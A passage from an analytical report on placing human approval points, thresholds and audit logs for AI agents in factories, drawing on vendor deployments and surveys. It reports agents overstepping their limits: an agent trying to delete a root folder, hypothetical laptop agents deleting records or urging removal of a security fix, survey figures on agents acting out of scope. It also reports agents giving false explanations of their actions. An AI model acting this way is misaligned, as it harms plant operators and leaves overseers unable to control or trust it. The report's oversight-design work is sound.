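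A reset must also apply to actions already in progress. Shajari gives each change in authority a new version number and rejects any waiting action approved under an earlier one. Tests with a simulated trading system showed that a gateway could do this. In the cell, a near miss at 03:00 would then also stop the offsets the agent had queued at 02:50.

### Who should own the thresholds

Panigrahi would have operations own the thresholds because it knows best what delays and errors cost. But managers who are judged on output also have a reason to review too little. If the cell stopped reviewing re-sequencings, its supervisors would immediately gain 120 minutes a day. The extra EUR 1,200 a day in losses would appear later, partly as late orders that another department has to explain.

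The quality department can correct for this. It already samples parts and investigates defects, and it doesn't gain output when reviews are removed. But it may err in the opposite direction and ask for more checking than the risk justifies, because delays rarely affect it.

IT controls the accounts, software versions and logs, so it is well placed to enforce a threshold and notice an unannounced change. It usually can't judge whether a difference of 0.01 mm matters on a finishing tool. The agent's supplier knows the model best and may see a fault at another customer before it appears at the plant, but it has a commercial interest in showing that the agent needs little supervision.

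A sensible division is for a named operations manager to own each threshold and for the quality team to run the audits. Either could tighten the checks alone, but both would have to agree to loosen them. Shajari notes that companies can extend this kind of separation of duties from human work to agents by requiring independent approval. IT would change a threshold only on a signed request. Manditereza recommends that each agent have one named owner, such as the site's maintenance engineering manager for a maintenance agent, who reviews its performance and investigates anomalies.

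The contract should set out the supplier's duties. CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), advises operators to have suppliers disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. It also recommends that operators control when AI features are switched off. A plant should add a requirement for advance notice of model changes, because an update it doesn't know about can't trigger a reset.

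### What an investigator needs

Suppose an assembly worker in the hypothetical cell finds an oversized bore three weeks after the agent changed the offset. By then the tool is gone, the supplier has updated the model and the supervisor doesn't remember the shift, so the investigation depends on what the software saved when the agent made the change.

*Soei* (2026), a paper on recording the work of software agents, lists four things a record should establish: who or what produced a change and on whose instruction, what independent evidence shows that it works, whether the record is complete and unaltered, and whether sensitive data got into it. The paper also includes a check on whether the evidence is newer than the change. This matters for an offset because a good bore measured before the offset was changed does not show that the next bore will be good.

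For each action, including those that software refused, the cell should save:

- the exact request, the machine, the tool, the part number and the time
- the measurements and documents the agent used, with their sources
- the versions of the model, instructions, software tools and limits
- the risk score, the threshold in force and the result of each automatic check
- the reviewer's name, decision and reason, or a note that the action was unreviewed or timed out
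- the value read back from the controller after the change
- the chance of selection for audit, and any later measurement of the part

The agent's own explanation is worth keeping, but it can be false, as in Joo and Kim's tests. The agent's user account must therefore not be able to edit or delete the other records.

The plant should log each threshold change in the same way, with the old value, the new value, the evidence and the people who approved it. If the oversized bore came from an offset that supervisors would have reviewed a month earlier, the investigator can see who removed the review requirement and which audit results they relied on.

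## How manufacturers place control points now

In most published accounts from 2025 and 2026, agents investigate problems, draft changes or make adjustments that are easy to undo, while people approve changes to production. Suppliers wrote many of these accounts, and many of the figures in them are forecasts.

### Agents at work in factories

The Factory Operations Blueprint, which NVIDIA described in detail in November 2026, is a reference design for an agent that manages other agents in a factory. Developers connect the plant's data and tools, then define which decisions an operator must review. In NVIDIA's example, a camera system flags a circuit board. The agents reinspect the board, have a robot carry it to rework, look for the cause and write a report with a recommended correction.

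This is a reasonable place to stop, because moving one board has little effect, while changing the machine that places the components would affect every later board. If a plant also lets the second inspection clear boards, it should audit some of the cleared boards.

At a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, agents built on the same design simulate ways to fit in a rush order. NVIDIA estimates that this could cut costs by up to 20%, but that figure is not a measured result. A simulation changes nothing on the production line, so a plant that copies this example needs its control point at the step that releases the new schedule.

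In June 2026, NVIDIA named four Taiwanese manufacturers as the first to deploy factory manager agents based on the design, but only Advantech had clearly put one to work in its own factories. Foxconn and Pegatron were using the design to build their agents, and Wistron was adopting it. Foxconn's system gives managers answers and action plans, and the company projects that it will improve the time needed to find root causes by 80% and reduce machine failures by 10%.

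HighByte, which sells software that connects factory data to AI, takes a stricter approach. Its agent for configuring data pipelines has manual, assisted and autonomous modes, according to *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an IIoT World article that HighByte sponsored. Production sites use the assisted mode, in which an operator accepts or rejects each change. HighByte's technology chief, Aron Semle, said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

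The article justifies this caution by arguing that a language model asked the same question a thousand times will give a different, probably wrong, answer at least once. That alone doesn't justify reviewing everything. In the invented cell, an error rate of 0.1% would barely justify reviewing feed changes, where review breaks even at 0.094%, and wouldn't justify reviewing re-sequencings or offsets. The argument for reviewing data pipelines may be stronger, because one mislabelled sensor could mislead every agent that reads it.

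Bayer, a HighByte customer, relies on permissions. Its engineers built tools that let an agent see and request only certain data from a drug plant's records. Another customer, the eye care company Alcon, set up data for predictive maintenance and quality monitoring across a whole plant in under a month. Its engineers had estimated that traditional methods would take a year. This comparison doesn't measure the quality of the resulting decisions.

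Three other accounts describe different divisions of work. NVIDIA reports on an agent that monitors assembly at Pegatron. Automation World's *Agentic AI* features interviews with Rockwell Automation and Augury, a machine-monitoring company, about their joint maintenance product. *Factory 2030 runs on more than code* is by Jung (2025), chief executive of Bosch Connected Industry, which develops software for Bosch's own plants and others.

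| System | What the agent does alone | What a person does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantech's energy agent | Manages heating, cooling and lighting | No approval step described | 10% less energy use, projected |
| Pegatron's assembly agent | Watches the work and sends alerts | Fixes the error | 67% fewer defects and 7% lower labour costs per line |
| Bayer's reporting agent | Retrieves permitted data and produces reports | Decides what to do about them | Staff no longer enter the clean room for these reports |
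| HighByte's pipeline agent | Drafts about 80% of the configuration work | Accepts or rejects each change | No error rate given |
| Rockwell and Augury's maintenance agent | Creates, ranks and assigns work orders | Carries out the repair | None given |
| Bosch's agents | Can rearrange shifts and reassign workers | Takes over when the agent's confidence is low | About EUR 1 million saved per plant a year |

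Advantech's agent has the most freedom. The lighting and heating it controls are usually easy to reset, but changes to them can still affect production. If a machine hall warms by 5 °C, an aluminium part 100 mm across grows by about 0.01 mm, which is the largest offset that counts as small in the invented cell. A plant that gives an agent control of the heating should set a narrow temperature range for areas where staff cut or measure precision parts.

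The Pegatron figures are among the few that describe results already achieved, but they measure the agent and the workers together. They don't show how many alerts were false or how many errors the agent missed.

In the Rockwell and Augury product, the first person to examine a diagnosis may be the technician who receives the work order. That is early enough if the technician inspects the machine before taking it apart, but too late if the plant has already stopped the machine and moved its jobs elsewhere, as in the bearing case. The companies start with critical equipment, where a missed fault costs the most but a needless stop is also expensive.

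Jung doesn't give the confidence level below which Bosch's agents defer to people, or any evidence that the agents' confidence is accurate. Agents can be badly overconfident, as Kaddour and colleagues found with software tasks. Jung also doesn't say whether the EUR 1 million figure subtracts the cost of the time people spend on reviews.

Many factory systems that companies call AI have no authority to act. Hsu (2026) reports in *'It can outthink me'* that GE Appliances uses cameras to detect assembly-line errors at its cooking appliance plant in Georgia. If a camera only raises an alarm, the manufacturer needs to test how many defects it misses but doesn't need an approval queue.

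### Engineering tools, demonstrations and published designs

Some of the boldest claims concern engineering work done before production starts. In May 2025, Siemens announced agents that it said could carry out entire processes without human intervention, with users choosing which tasks to delegate. That choice is the control point, and after a user delegates a task, the plant needs limits and audits to control the agent's individual actions.

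Siemens now sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which plans, executes and checks automation engineering tasks. The company says the agent makes this work up to 50% more efficient (Manufacturing Digital, *How Siemens Deployed One of the First Industrial AI Agents*, 2026). At the Hannover Messe trade fair in April, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated similar agents that design a control system and test it in a digital twin before anyone installs hardware.

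Engineering has a natural control point, because someone can review an agent's finished program before it reaches a machine. If the reviewer catches a mistake, the manufacturer loses only design time. The same agent would need much tighter limits if it could edit the program of a running line.

Tulip, which sells software for factory operations, publishes a rule for agents in what it calls the advisory zone. These agents may read production data and rank possible actions, but a person must approve any change to setpoints, schedules or system records.

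van Schalkwyk and Whiteley propose that a digital twin check every agent's request against current conditions and rules, and log the decision. They describe this as already working in production and point to digital twins in factories, hospitals and power plants. But a plant can have a working digital twin without using it to check an agent's requests, so this is weak evidence that the whole arrangement is in use.

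Chinese organisations are also working on how to test industrial agents. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December 2026 included a forum on the agents' reliability and how they work together. The forum suggests interest in testing, but it does not show how Chinese plants divide decisions between agents and people.

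### What the surveys measure

Surveys cover AI in manufacturing more broadly but include little about control points. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Manufacturing* (2026) is based on a survey, conducted with Sapio Research, of more than 350 decision-makers in 19 countries at firms with annual revenue above $100 million. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026) covers more than 140 manufacturers. The summary of Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026) gives no sample size.

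An earlier Deloitte survey, from 2025, covered 600 executives at large companies with headquarters or operations in the United States (Holmes, 2026, *AI manufacturing must start with workers*). The security company Darktrace asked security professionals about their worries (IMPO, *How AI Adoption Is Creating Unseen Vulnerabilities on the Factory Floor*).

| Survey | Selected results | What they measure |
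|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 59% are deploying AI at scale; 40% call cybersecurity an obstacle | Reported adoption and concerns |
| Deloitte, 2026 | 84% see measurable value; about 20% of use cases are scaled; 79% cite the risk of disrupting operations | Reported value, adoption and concerns |
| Grant Thornton | 7% have a tested plan for AI incidents; 12% are confident of passing an independent governance audit | Preparation and confidence |
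| Deloitte, 2025 | 29% use AI or machine learning across a facility or network | Reported adoption |
| Darktrace | 78% worry about employees' use of AI agents | Concern |

The adoption figures look inconsistent partly because they count different things. A company can deploy AI at scale while most of its projects remain pilots. The figures also cover much more than agents. Deloitte's 2026 survey found that 40% of respondents used generative or agentic AI, which includes tools that only write text. Another figure, 18% for physical AI and closed-loop systems, is closer to a count of systems that act on production, but it doesn't show which actions need approval.

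Cisco also concludes that companies must shift from human-in-the-loop workflows to machine-to-machine decisions if they want to scale AI. It bases this on questions about investment priorities and important technologies. The answers show that manufacturers want more sensors, robots and computing power, but they don't show that removing human approval is safe or profitable. Cisco sells equipment that such a shift would require.

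In 43% of the manufacturers it covers, IT and operational technology teams collaborate little or not at all. Those teams would struggle to divide the work on control points as the invented cell does, where operations sets a threshold and IT enforces it.

None of these results shows how many of an agent's actions people review, how many errors they catch or what the remaining errors cost.

### How developers limit agents

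For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents. The study was not confined to manufacturing, and the developers came most often from customer support, IT and corporate services. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and listed the controls for it.

Only seven of the 35 developers described steps in which users confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions. Eight limited the agent's tools or how it could use them, 14 checked its actions or results automatically, and 15 restricted it to predetermined actions or forms of output. The other 28 developers may still use approvals, because the interviews examined only one risk in detail. But the counts suggest that a survey limited to human approval would miss much of what developers do to control agents.

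These controls have drawbacks. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work involved, and 12 said that reducing risk could make the agent perform worse. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they used another AI model. Some teams wrote their rules into the agent's instructions, and one developer complained that such constraints "are not really constraints."

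The interviews also suggest that calculated thresholds are rare because risk is hard to assess. Ten developers struggled to assess it, partly because they lacked reliable examples of right and wrong results. A developer of a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Some factory actions are easier to check. For example, an operator can measure a bore after a tool offset changes. Schedules are harder to judge because nobody sees how a rejected schedule would have turned out.

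### Incidents and inherited access

There are few public reports of agents causing losses in plants. Published accounts of the deployments described here include savings and forecasts but no counts of wrong actions or near misses. The lack of reports doesn't show that the agents are safe, because companies have little reason to publish their mistakes, and many of these agents can't change production on their own.

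Broader surveys suggest that unwanted actions are common. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports that these events affected the firms' business or customers. Neither result is specific to manufacturing, and acting out of scope could mean anything from opening the wrong file to deleting a database, so a plant can't use either figure as an error rate.

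The IBM interviews describe the closest thing to a documented near miss. A cybersecurity team flagged one developer's IT agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the folder that contains all the others. This happened on an office system, but an agent on an engineer's laptop could reach a factory's systems in a similar way.

Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* explains that an agent on a laptop works with the permissions of whoever is logged in. If an engineer can open a control system's settings, so can the agent, even though the plant never approved an agent for that system.

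The article gives two hypothetical examples. In one, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a laptop, and the agent deletes old production records from a shared drive. In the other, an agent recommends removing a software update to restore a technician's remote connection. The technician agrees, which also removes a fix for a serious security flaw. Human approval fails here because the agent's request addresses the connection problem, which the technician can see, but doesn't mention the security flaw.

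Suppose an engineer in the invented cell uses such an agent while connected to machine 2. The 0.01 mm limit on the official agent's account wouldn't apply, because the laptop agent uses the engineer's account. A limit in the machine's controller could still stop a large offset if that limit covers values sent over the network. The log might also attribute the change to the engineer, so some agent errors could already be recorded as human errors.

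Manufacturing Business Technology recommends giving each account only the access it needs and separating parts of the network. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* also describes moving agents off users' devices into managed workspaces, where people must approve every action that changes a system and a central log records the activity. The "AI factories" in the title are data centres, but a plant could use the same arrangement for its engineers' agents. The inventory of an agent's actions should therefore also cover the accounts of staff who use AI tools.

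### Fixed tiers or calculated thresholds

Most of the published accounts describe fixed tiers, in which the type of action determines whether a person reviews it. Tulip and HighByte require approval for every change of a certain kind, and NVIDIA's factory design lets developers decide which actions need approval. Bosch uses the agent's confidence to decide when a person steps in, but publishes no cut-off. None of the accounts describes a threshold calculated from measured error rates and losses.

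Fixed tiers have several advantages over calculated thresholds. A plant can use them on the first day, before it has any data on errors. An operator can predict which requests will need approval, and an auditor can search the log for feed changes made without it. With a calculated threshold, the auditor also needs the risk score, the data behind it and the cut-off in force that day. A supplier's update can also make the score wrong overnight, but it doesn't affect a rule that every feed change needs approval.

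The disadvantage is wasted review. The invented cell shows how much this depends on where the plant draws the tiers:

| Rule (all figures invented) | Reviews per day | Minutes per day | Loss that still gets through per day | Saving per day after labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 235 | 625 | EUR 1,072 | EUR 3,663 |
| Approve all feed changes and re-sequencings only | 25 | 195 | EUR 1,760 | EUR 3,405 |
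| Also approve the 40 offsets with the highest risk scores | 65 | 275 | EUR 1,248 | EUR 3,837 |

Approving every change, as Tulip recommends, would overload the supervisors. The estimated saving is also optimistic because it assumes they would still catch 80% of errors. Only about 1.4% of the requests they reviewed would be wrong, compared with 4.2% under the third rule, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

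The second rule uses fixed tiers and achieves 89% of the third rule's saving, so most of the benefit comes from knowing roughly what each type of error costs. This doesn't require scoring individual actions. The plant can do the calculation once, write the result as a short list and revise it when the costs or error rates change.

The risk score adds EUR 432 a day, or EUR 108,000 over 250 working days. To build it, staff measured the results of 10,000 offsets, which would cost EUR 20,000 at two minutes each. The gain would cover that in about 46 working days, excluding the cost of the software. But if the cell had to keep measuring every bore because of frequent model updates, the measurements would cost EUR 400 a day, nearly all of the gain.

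A more detailed fixed rule may give much of the same benefit. For example, the cell could review offsets only on finishing tools near the end of their life. If this selects 50 offsets a day and 3% of them are wrong, the reviews save EUR 380 a day after labour, compared with EUR 432 for the score. An operator can check the tool's age on the screen, and the rule still works after a model update. The cell should try a rule like this first and build a risk score only if past cases show that the extra savings would cover its upkeep.
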